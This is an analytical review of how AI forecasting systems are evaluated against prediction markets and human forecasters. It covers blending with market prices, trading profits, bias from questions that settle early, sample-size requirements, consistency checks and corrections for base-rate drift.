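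The 442 scored worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. The analysis describes this as the price they were shown, but ForecastBench takes the price in the prompt ten days earlier, when it is less accurate (0.084 against 0.077). The Forecasting Research Institute defends using the later price because entrants with search tools can look it up. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 systems score better than the older price, although the analysis doesn't test whether those leads are significant. The 442 may also include some of ForecastBench's own runs in which the model was given no price.

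The finding that nobody beat the price is weaker than it sounds, because the test could not have detected just one or two excellent forecasters. With 2,000 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and after the correction, entries with that p-value count as winners only if there are at least six of them. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 would still have been too high in a test with more redraws.

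The author argues that the tests of Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction, because other people had named both weeks earlier. That is fair for the superforecasters (p = 0.017), who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less so for Cassi. The Institute named Cassi's system because of its high ranking, which was based on many of the same questions. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that Cassi's forecasts add information to the market price. For most of the other entries, there is strong evidence that they were less accurate than an up-to-date price. Some of them might still improve a forecast that combines them with the price, but the analysis didn't test this.

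The analysis doesn't show how many entrants copied the market price. The forecasts of 77 entries correlated with the price at above 0.95, but half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Any well-informed forecaster would be close to the price on those questions.

### Forecasts that add to the price

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster gives better evidence that AI forecasters have information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They asked about each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. The forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. A blend with one-third of the weight on the forecaster scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone.

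The forecaster cannot have been copying the market price, because its forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. This figure follows from the formula above, given a best weight of 0.33 and a gap of 0.015 between the two scores. In a live test on 1,750 open markets, with prices and market websites blocked, the typical difference was about 23 points.

The size of the disagreement is also a reason for caution. Moving the price one-third of the way towards a forecast 21 points away changes it by seven points, and traders in a busy market could profit greatly from an average error that large. The 95% interval for the weight is 0.12 to 0.47, and at the lower end the correction is only about 2.5 points. The 1,610 questions share just 322 outcomes, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Leaked news could also have helped the forecaster,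 although the team's own estimate of leakage is low. The team compared the blend with the raw price, so part of the gain may have come from correcting the market's calibration.

The forecaster did better in two smaller tests. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, it scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. But that was the older price from ForecastBench's prompt, so the forecaster may have had more recent news. In the live test, it scored 0.100 on the 64 markets that closed in time, compared with 0.111 for the market. That difference can't be due to leaked outcomes, but it could easily be due to chance.

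Tiwari and colleagues ran the largest test of blending AI forecasts with outside ones, using 4,974 questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series. They compared the blend with a recalibrated version of each outside forecast, so better calibration of the outside forecasts alone could not explain any gain. Their four open models had no search tools, and the best of them scored 0.095 against 0.076 for the outside forecasts (lower is better). The blend still improved on the outside forecasts by 3.4%, to 0.073.

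Most of the improvement came from places with less competition. The blend lowered the Brier score by 0.0037 on Manifold, where people bet play money, but by only 0.0004 on Polymarket, which could be chance. Across markets and crowds, the weight on the models fell from 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 for the quarter with the most. The models made these forecasts after the events. A check on 1,173 later questions found a similar gain, but it was not statistically significant.

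Blending also helped in *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on whether someone will say a particular word. These markets are narrow, and a model that has read many past speeches or company calls may have an advantage there.

### When models can see the odds

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* compared four AI agents with bookmakers' odds on all 104 matches. Its Brier score adds up the errors for win, draw and loss, so its values are higher than those above. The odds scored best, at 0.469, and the agents scored from 0.471 (Claude and Grok) to 0.483 (Gemini). On the logarithmic score, Grok and Claude did slightly better than the odds. Differences this small mean little over 104 matches. The agents also had an advantage because they forecast a day before kick-off, while many of the odds were opening prices, set earlier.

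The agents' probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the odds. The agents may have copied the odds, but Gemini mentioned them in only 12% of its forecasts and its probabilities were still close to them. Another possible explanation is that everyone who follows football has much the same information about which team is stronger.

Each agent could also place a virtual bet of up to $100 per match:

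| | Return on all bets | Bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −18% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT | +8% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini | +4% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | +10% | 5% | +33% |

Grok's 33% comes from five bets. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10%, as much as the best agent, because favourites won more often than the odds implied. The profits are therefore no evidence that the agents knew more than the bookmaker.

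Prophet Arena, the live benchmark that gives models the market price along with the news, produced a similar tie. Yang and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.042 against the market's 0.069. Better knowledge could explain this, but so could the tendency of most models to give less extreme probabilities than the market, which lowers ECE whenever prices are too extreme.

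The models did better than the market well before the event and worse in the last hours, when prices react quickly to news. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the final three hours to test reasoning rather than access to news. This choice is reasonable, but it removes the period when the market does best.

### The Silicon Valley Bank objection

Good Judgment argues that an AI tied to market prices will follow them even when markets overreact. It gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices moved sharply towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The superforecasters correctly kept their forecasts almost unchanged, because the Fed had given no such signal.

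Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the Fed's rate decisions. The system did as well as the market but no better, and it wrote in explaining one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Another Good Judgment example is GPT-4.5, whose ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

Tiwari and colleagues' results support the concern about anchoring. When they showed the models the outside forecast, adding the models' forecasts to a blend helped about half as much. Seeing the price apparently reduces what a model contributes.

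The best reply is that developers can withhold the market price from an AI forecaster. The AIA Forecaster worked without it in the live test, disagreed widely with the market and did about as well. A system that can't see prices doesn't have to follow a sudden swing in them, though it may still overreact to the same news as the traders. The Silicon Valley Bank example didn't involve an AI, and one episode chosen by a company with a commercial interest can't show how often ignoring the market works. In the World Cup study, Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, bet against the favourite more than half the time, and lost money.

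### Do trading profits prove anything?

A forecaster's profit depends on how it bets as well as what it knows, so profit alone doesn't prove that it knows more than the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, the forecaster says 90% and the true chance is 60%. The price is much closer to the true chance than the forecast is, but the forecaster still makes an average of ten cents per contract by buying, because the true chance is also above the price.

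An accurate forecaster can also lose money. Suppose a system spends a dollar on each of two contracts:

| Price | Forecast | True chance | Average profit on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 70% | 70% | +40 cents |
| 5 cents | 6% | 2% | −60 cents |

The forecasts are much better than the prices overall, since the first corrects a 20-point error and the second is only one point worse than the price. But a dollar buys twenty of the cheap contracts, so the small mistake costs more than the large insight earns. Gu and colleagues show that betting in proportion to the disagreement avoids this problem. If a trader with forecast p buys 2(p − q) contracts at price q, and the true chance is π, the average profit before costs is

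[(q − π)² − (p − π)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is never negative, so any forecaster who beats the price on average makes a profit if trading costs are small enough. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a small preliminary test, that changing only the rules for choosing and sizing bets improved a system's results.

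Prophet Arena simulated betting one dollar on every market. GPT-5 got back 94 cents per dollar, the best result among the five models that Yang and colleagues chose as representative from a set of 23. Betting with the market's own probabilities got back 90 cents per dollar.

AI models have done worse when trading with real money. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. One cause was the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, which was often two to five cents per contract. Over a month on Polymarket, the same models lost only about 1% on average, but one made no trades and another made 18. These were early-2026 models with simple tools, so specialised systems may do better.

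In the same study, four newer models traded with simulated money on Polymarket for three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6%, two models roughly broke even and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%. A company that ran four such bots could appear successful by advertising only the best result. Simulated trades also go through even when no real trader would have taken the other side, which matters most in thin markets.

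Exchange rules can create apparent profits too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that fees and betting limits on the exchange PredictIt kept some prices too low, so the profit on those contracts didn't come from better forecasting. It also found that someone who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar, before fees, by trading against Kalshi on the national presidential result. An AI that copied one exchange's prices could therefore have appeared to beat the other.

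The most striking claims come from the founders of forecasting companies. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that one founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another's was beating the stock market by 25%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes these claims but cites no audited accounts. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi, also traded there with real money for a month and call their results encouraging but preliminary.

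If the first founder's account is accurate and nobody added money along the way, luck is a poor explanation. A trader with no advantage has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, even without fees. But Kalshi has many traders, and we hear only about the winners. The founder also said that the AI could not do this again because it had already taken the easy money. Alexander suggests that such bots profit partly by checking hundreds of markets a week for errors too small to be worth a person's time. That would be a real advantage in neglected markets, but it is weak evidence that the AI can forecast better than the price in a busy one.

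## What does waiting for outcomes do to the evidence?

A live forecast can't be scored until its question settles, and by then the model may be out of date. Because of the wait, organisers also tend to choose questions that settle soon. If only some of the questions have settled, the scores can make a good forecaster look bad.

### Old models and short questions

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. A preliminary ranking takes about ten days because it needs only 225 settled dataset questions. Models are replaced quickly by comparison. Nine of the ten models that Wang, Wang and Deng tested for FABench came out between July and October 2026.

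FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) notes that a developer who changes a bot's prompt today learns only months later whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the rival bots have all changed, and nobody can rerun last season with the old prompt.

The delay is much worse for long-range questions. A five-year forecast that settles in December 2026 had to be made by a model from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Most tests therefore use questions that settle within weeks or months. A presentation from ForecastBench (2025) lists eight horizons for each dataset question, from 7 days to 10 years, but the benchmark began in 2024, so the longest horizon it can have scored so far is one year. Nobody yet knows how well calibrated AI forecasts are over five years.

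### The questions that settle first

Scoring long questions as they settle doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within five years, and each event has a 5% chance per year of happening if it hasn't happened already. The chance over five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so a well-calibrated forecaster says 23% every time. After one year, about five questions have settled as yes, but none can settle as no until the five years are up.

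| Time since forecast | Settled | Settled yes | Brier score for saying 23% | Brier score for saying 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 years | 19 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 5 years | 100 | 23 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

A question about whether something will happen within five years can settle early only as yes. Until the five years are up, every settled event that a calibrated forecaster called 23% likely has happened, so the forecaster looks badly underconfident, while someone who says 90% to everything scores nearly perfectly. The bias reverses for questions about whether something will last. "Will the ceasefire hold for five years?" can settle early only as no, so a calibrated 77% looks far too high.

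*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured the effect on Metaculus. Of the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had settled by August 2024, 35 (1.7%) had deadlines still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of yes by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. The effect would be much larger in a set made up mostly of questions with distant deadlines.

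FABench, a set of 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, shows how easily this bias can arise. Its deadlines run up to 184 days after 1 July, but every question had settled within 78 days, so questions with later deadlines were included only if they settled early. One Polymarket question was whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. Polymarket questions had to settle by 16 September, so this one could be included only if the answer was yes. The bias probably affects FABench as a whole only modestly, since the median deadline was 62 days and some of the later deadlines were for scheduled reports, where the question could settle either way.

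The simplest remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, regardless of when they settled. Lehmann prefers asking for the probability of the event in each period. In the example above, the forecaster would also give each event a 5% chance of happening in the first year. After that year, all 100 first-year forecasts could be scored, and about five would settle yes and 95 no. ForecastBench's fixed horizons have the same advantage.

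Early settlement can also change what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards should exaggerate the chance of an early event if they are scored as soon as the event happens. By their argument, someone who values a reward 10% more for each year sooner should say 26% instead of 23% on the five-year questions. Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence of such exaggeration in data from a real tournament. Human forecasts of unscheduled events may therefore be a biased standard for AI. Training a model on questions as they settle could also teach it a similar bias.

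### How many questions a verdict needs

Even after every question has settled, there may be too few to tell two forecasters apart. If they give probabilities p and q for an event with outcome o, the difference between their squared errors is

(p − o)² − (q − o)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2o)

For forecasts near 50%, the second factor is close to 1 or −1, so the difference varies by about as much as the forecasters disagree. If they typically disagree by 20 percentage points, its standard deviation is about 0.2. The average over n independent questions then has a 95% margin of error of

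1.96 × 0.2 / √n

Reducing the margin of error to 0.01 takes about 1,500 questions. Even then, a test would detect a true lead of 0.01 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,100 questions.

Many comparisons with people or markets use far fewer questions. *The Copier Line* counts only 57 settled market questions behind the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster led the market by 0.011 in a live test of 64 questions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.05 in both cases.

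Comparing similar systems takes fewer questions because their forecasts differ less. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, reports that its system leads the best single-model agent in its table by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003, on 1,810 shared questions. That implies that the per-question score differences have a standard deviation of only about 0.065. With that standard deviation, 160 questions would give a margin of error of 0.01.

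These numbers assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,500 questions in groups of ten are worth about 270, and the margin grows from 0.01 to 0.024.

Testers have to check calibration at each probability level, which takes even more questions. They need about 320 independent forecasts at 70% alone to estimate the true frequency of those events to within five percentage points.

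Producing enough questions is no longer the main obstacle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and settled 1,499 questions automatically. An expert checked 100 and found two wrong outcomes and two questions that the system should have cancelled. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between similar forecasters, but they matter when measuring calibration for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated at 99% will appear right 97% of the time.

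### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasting errors can be detected before any question resolves. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, at least one forecast is wrong, because the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts against ten rules, of which this is the simplest. Another is that the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, must equal the chance of both.

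They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For probabilities a and b of an event and its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%, but the second is a worse mistake because 1% implies very different odds from 11%, the forecast that would be consistent with 89%.

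The researchers then compared inconsistency with Brier scores for forecasters built on eight models from 2024. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q if P happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
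| Error rate on MMLU, a known-answer benchmark | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the known-answer benchmark did. But it was the best of ten checks tried on a small group of forecasters, so some of its lead may be luck. More capable models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so the two would correlate even if consistency didn't improve accuracy.

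Forcing a model to be consistent is a stricter test of the link between consistency and accuracy. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two consistency rules, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or follow the other rules better. A forecaster can also pass several consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a newer system. For each ForecastBench question, a model wrote related questions, such as whether the opposite would happen or whether a higher threshold would be reached. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each question separately. A smaller model trained for the task then read all the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised the forecasts together. The table compares this method with others on 1,587 questions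 from May to July 2026. Inconsistency here is the gap between 100% and the sum of probabilities that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
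| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |

Two methods removed all the inconsistency, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. The trained model's gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% without access to the reasoning, so most of the improvement depended on reconsidering the evidence. Consistency checks can therefore expose a careless forecaster, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, especially if the developer has optimised for them, and even weaker evidence of calibration. A model that wrongly gives a ceasefire a 90% chance of holding can still make perfectly consistent forecasts about everything that follows from it.

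Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can run these checks today, but nobody will know until 2028 whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Replaying past events

A replay is a backtest in which the model can search an archive of old news, and it has the usual risk of leaks. FutureSearch's latest set has 1,907 questions, and testing a system on all of them takes hours and costs about $2,000.

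In FABench, Wang, Wang and Deng gave eight models an archive of about 20 million news pages and a screened web search. GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score, 0.173, compared with 0.209 without research and 0.236 for always forecasting the base rate. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the models' average gain. Because every page in it dates from before the forecasts, leaked web pages can't explain most of the gain.

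On FABench, GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their accuracy was similar. With 287 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra may be very well calibrated on these questions. However, the agents that wrote the questions in five of the nine domains could search the open web after the forecast date, so some questions may reflect events after that date.

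*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 230 Polymarket events, replaying each event on several successive dates. All twelve did better with research tools, but none matched the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the models' progress over time by resampling whole events, which avoids treating several forecasts of the same event as independent.

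However, the set is unsuitable for measuring calibration because it excludes events for which the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 95% on 100 events, of which 95 happen. If the filter removes 80 of the correct forecasts, 15 correct and five wrong ones remain, and the forecaster appears to be right only 75% of the time. The filter also removes many of the market's best forecasts, which makes the market's lead over the models more impressive.

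FutureSearch says rankings from its replays match live rankings, and its system was first among 163 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament when it made this claim. It acknowledges that developers can overfit a benchmark they use repeatedly. Even if the ranking is reliable, the probabilities may be miscalibrated in live use, since every system could be overconfident by the same amount.

### Disguising past events

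Replays work only for events that happened after a model's training. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, tried to use older events by disguising them. They replaced the names in five real stories, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the US, and shifted all the dates in each story by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify the events, and the researchers revised or rejected any disguise that failed. Six models read each story up to one of 25 dates and forecast what came next.

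Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' scores by only one point out of 100. The researchers take this as evidence that memory hardly helped. But the difference would also be small if the models had recognised the stories even without the real names and dates.

GPT-5.5 did best, with a "calibration score" of 75.3, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. The score is based on the average absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, so it doesn't measure calibration as defined here, and it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. The models ranked in the same order under the Brier score.

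The separate scores for true and false events imply that Claude Opus 4.8 gave an average probability of 46% to events that happened and 16% to events that didn't. About half the events happened, so its forecasts were too low by almost 20 points on average. GPT-5.5's averages were 74% and 22%, which leaves almost no overall bias. But the researchers chose the share of true events, so Claude's lower forecasts might suit real questions better.

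SocietyBench has 25,364 of these questions, but they all come from five stories. If the correlation between scores within a story were only 0.1, the full set would carry about as much information as 50 independent questions. The benchmark also gives short horizons more weight, so a question 90 days ahead counts about a fifth as much as one that settles immediately.

### Calibration by horizon

Few studies separate forecasts by how far ahead they were made, and those that do mostly measure accuracy rather than calibration. Li and colleagues tested models on Polymarket questions without access to news, and they acknowledge treating questions that settled weeks after the training cutoff the same as those that settled months after it.

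*LEAP* (2026) compares a model's direct forecasts with those from a method that weighs pieces of evidence separately. The direct forecasts were overconfident, and the second method's advantage grew as the horizon lengthened from 7 to 30 to 60 days. This may mean that overconfidence gets worse at longer horizons, but the second method's greater accuracy could also explain the trend.

FutureSearch found that a longer horizon can reveal differences between systems built on the same model that a shorter one misses. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 with its own research software and with Anthropic's. The two versions tied when forecasting 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the Brier score of FutureSearch's version was almost unchanged at about 0.145, while that of Anthropic's version had worsened to 0.154.

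In Forecast-Dojo, the market's advantage over the average model was smallest early in an event's life and grew as news arrived. With research tools but no notes from earlier dates, the average model had a Brier score of 0.670 in the first third, compared with 0.597 for the market (lower is better). In the last third, the model scored 0.606 and the market 0.438. These scores don't show how much of the gap is due to calibration, because Brier scores combine it with discrimination.

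The clearest evidence on calibration itself comes from models that predict series of numbers, not from language models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares short-term and long-term versions of the same tasks. Calibration error at the worst point in the forecast rose from 0.130 in the short-term versions to 0.297 in the long-term ones. Averaging over all the points hid much of this increase because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Averaging could also hide the errors of a language model that is underconfident about next week and overconfident about next year. ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts will resolve in 2027 and show how well models from 2024 were calibrated.

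## What happens when base rates change?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another, even if the way it works hasn't changed. A common cause is base-rate drift, where the share of questions that resolve yes differs between the set used to tune the forecaster and the set it now faces. A short formula can correct for only a particular kind of drift.

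### One forecaster, several calibrations

Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues studied about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Their main result, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), was that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. But the probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to a Hebrew-language report on the study, *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026).

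A forecaster's errors on different topics can cancel out. Suppose its forecasts are always ten points too high on technology and ten points too low on elections. Its average error is zero on a set with equal numbers of both, but if nine questions in ten are about technology, its forecasts are eight points too high on average, even though its error on each topic is the same.

An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows the same dependence in an AI system. They trained their calibrator, a small model that adjusts another model's forecasts, partly on human forecasts, and tested what happened when those forecasts were wrong. Lowering them all by ten points did no harm: the expected calibration error (ECE) of Claude Sonnet 4's adjusted forecasts was 0.030, compared with 0.036 normally. Raising them all by ten points increased it to 0.109. This is because 83% of the test questions resolved no, which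 favored low forecasts. If most questions had resolved yes, the results might well have been reversed.

### The correction

The correction uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the base rate moves from π to π′, a forecast of p becomes

new odds = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

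Suppose a forecast of 60% was right on a set where 40% of questions resolve yes, and the forecaster then moves to one where only 20% do. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.667 to 0.25, a ratio of 0.375. Multiplying the forecast's odds of 1.5 by 0.375 gives 0.5625, so the adjusted forecast is 36%.

Counting questions gives the same answer. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 questions in the old set resolved yes, and the forecaster said 60% on 200 of the 1,000. If it was calibrated, 120 of those 200 resolved yes and 80 resolved no, so it said 60% on 30% of the yes questions and 13.3% of the no questions. If those shares stay the same in a new set with 200 yes questions and 800 no questions, it will say 60% on 60 yes questions and about 107 no questions, and only 36% of its 60% forecasts will resolve yes.

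The same change of base rate affects other forecasts as follows:

| Forecast that was right at a 40% base rate | Right at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 88% |

The correction adds the same amount to every forecast's log-odds, here ln 0.375, or −0.98. It is therefore Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, so only the shift changes. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it can move a 60% forecast towards 50% but never below 50%.

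A forecaster that doesn't adjust to a new base rate can appear to improve even as its calibration worsens. Suppose it gives a probability of 70% on 40 of 100 questions and 20% on the other 60, and is perfectly calibrated, so 28 of the first group and 12 of the second resolve yes. In a new set of 100 questions with a 20% base rate, it gives 70% on 30 questions, of which 14 resolve yes, and 20% on the other 70, of which 6 do. Its probabilities are now too high in both groups, but its Brier score, where lower is better, has fallen from 0.18 to 0.155.

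| | Old questions | New questions, uncorrected | New questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.155 | 0.130 |
| Skill score | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The uncorrected forecasts have a better Brier score than before because questions with a low base rate are easier, but the forecasts are now barely better than giving the base rate every time. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, is the same throughout because it doesn't depend on how many questions resolve yes.

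### When the correction fails

The formula is right only if the evidence that precedes a yes looks the same as it did under the old base rate, and likewise for a no. The count above depends on the forecaster still giving a 60% forecast on 30% of the yes questions and on 13.3% of the no questions.

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether mergers will go through, and a new regulator blocks more of them. If the regulator still publicly criticises the mergers it is going to block and no others, criticism distinguishes the two groups as well as it did before, and multiplying the forecaster's odds by a constant corrects for the change. If the regulator criticises every merger, criticism no longer helps the forecaster tell which ones will be blocked, and the correction can't restore that information.

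The formula also fails if the forecasts already account for the change. A model with information about the new regulator may have already lowered its forecasts. In that case, a 60% forecast needs no correction, and the formula would wrongly lower it to 36%.

### When the mix of questions changes

A base rate can change just because someone has chosen different questions. The table compares the percentage of questions that resolved yes in the full records of two exchanges, from Le, with the percentage in the sample of 300 Kalshi questions that Nel used for KalshiBench.

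| Topic | Kalshi | Polymarket | KalshiBench sample (number of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 41.3 | 35.3 | 34.9 (83) |
| Politics | 40.2 | 30.7 | 52.7 (55) |
| Elections | in politics | in politics | 20.8 (24) |
| Crypto | 40.7 | 44.3 | 27.3 (11) |
| Entertainment | 38.0 | – | 36.2 (47) |
| Finance | 37.7 | – | 12.5 (8) |
| Weather | 24.0 | – | 33.3 (9) |
| Companies | – | – | 60.0 (30) |

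The KalshiBench rates vary most, from 12.5% to 60%, but the groups are small. The 12.5% for finance is one yes out of eight questions, which is too few to justify adjusting a forecast. If the true rate were 37.7%, as in Le's much larger sample, a group of eight would contain at most one yes about 13% of the time.

The gap between elections and politics is probably real, and comes from how the exchange writes its questions. If an election has five candidates and a separate question for each, one question resolves yes and four resolve no. Across the two KalshiBench groups combined, 43% of the questions resolved yes, close to the 40.2% Le reports for politics with elections included.

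A forecaster that is calibrated within every topic needs no correction when the mix of topics changes. Suppose it assigns 20% to every election question and 60% to every company question, and both are calibrated. With equal numbers of each, the base rate is 40%. If elections then make up 90% of the questions, the base rate falls to 24%, but the forecasts are still calibrated. Applying the formula would change them to 11% and 42%, and both would be wrong. The assumption fails here because most yes answers used to come from company questions and now come from election questions, so the typical question that resolves yes is different. It makes sense to check the yes rate within each topic before applying a correction.

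Calibration can also differ when base rates are the same. Politics and sports markets on Kalshi resolve yes at almost the same rate, yet a few days before the outcome, political prices were much too close to 50% while sports prices were about right. Correcting for the base rate shifts all forecasts in the same direction, so it can't fix political prices, which need to move away from 50% in both directions.

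Differences in how often questions resolve yes help explain why the standard corrections that Dai and colleagues tested failed on Kalshi. Only 17% of their test questions from Metaculus and Polymarket resolved yes. Forecasting 17% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.141, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.142 after Platt scaling. The correction had made the model well calibrated largely by shifting its forecasts toward no. On Kalshi as a whole, 38% of contracts resolve yes. If the base rate rises from 17% to 38%, a correct forecast of 20% should become 43%. The 38% and 43% figures may differ for the Kalshi questions they tested, which excluded sports, crypto and weather.

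In the same study, the passage of time weakened the correction less. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on questions from the same sites that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. A correction can therefore last several months when the questions come from the same source, at least if nothing important changes in the world.

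### When the world changes: forecasts of AI progress

Sometimes events become more or less likely while the questions about them stay the same. Forecasts of AI progress are the best-documented recent case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved at the time.

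On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). By December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems, but nobody has claimed the prize money. The exact wording of a forecasting question therefore matters a great deal, since a question about winning a prize could still resolve no.

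One surprise is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated forecaster who says 5% is caught out one time in twenty. But other forecasts about AI went wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of them, including his own:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
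| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

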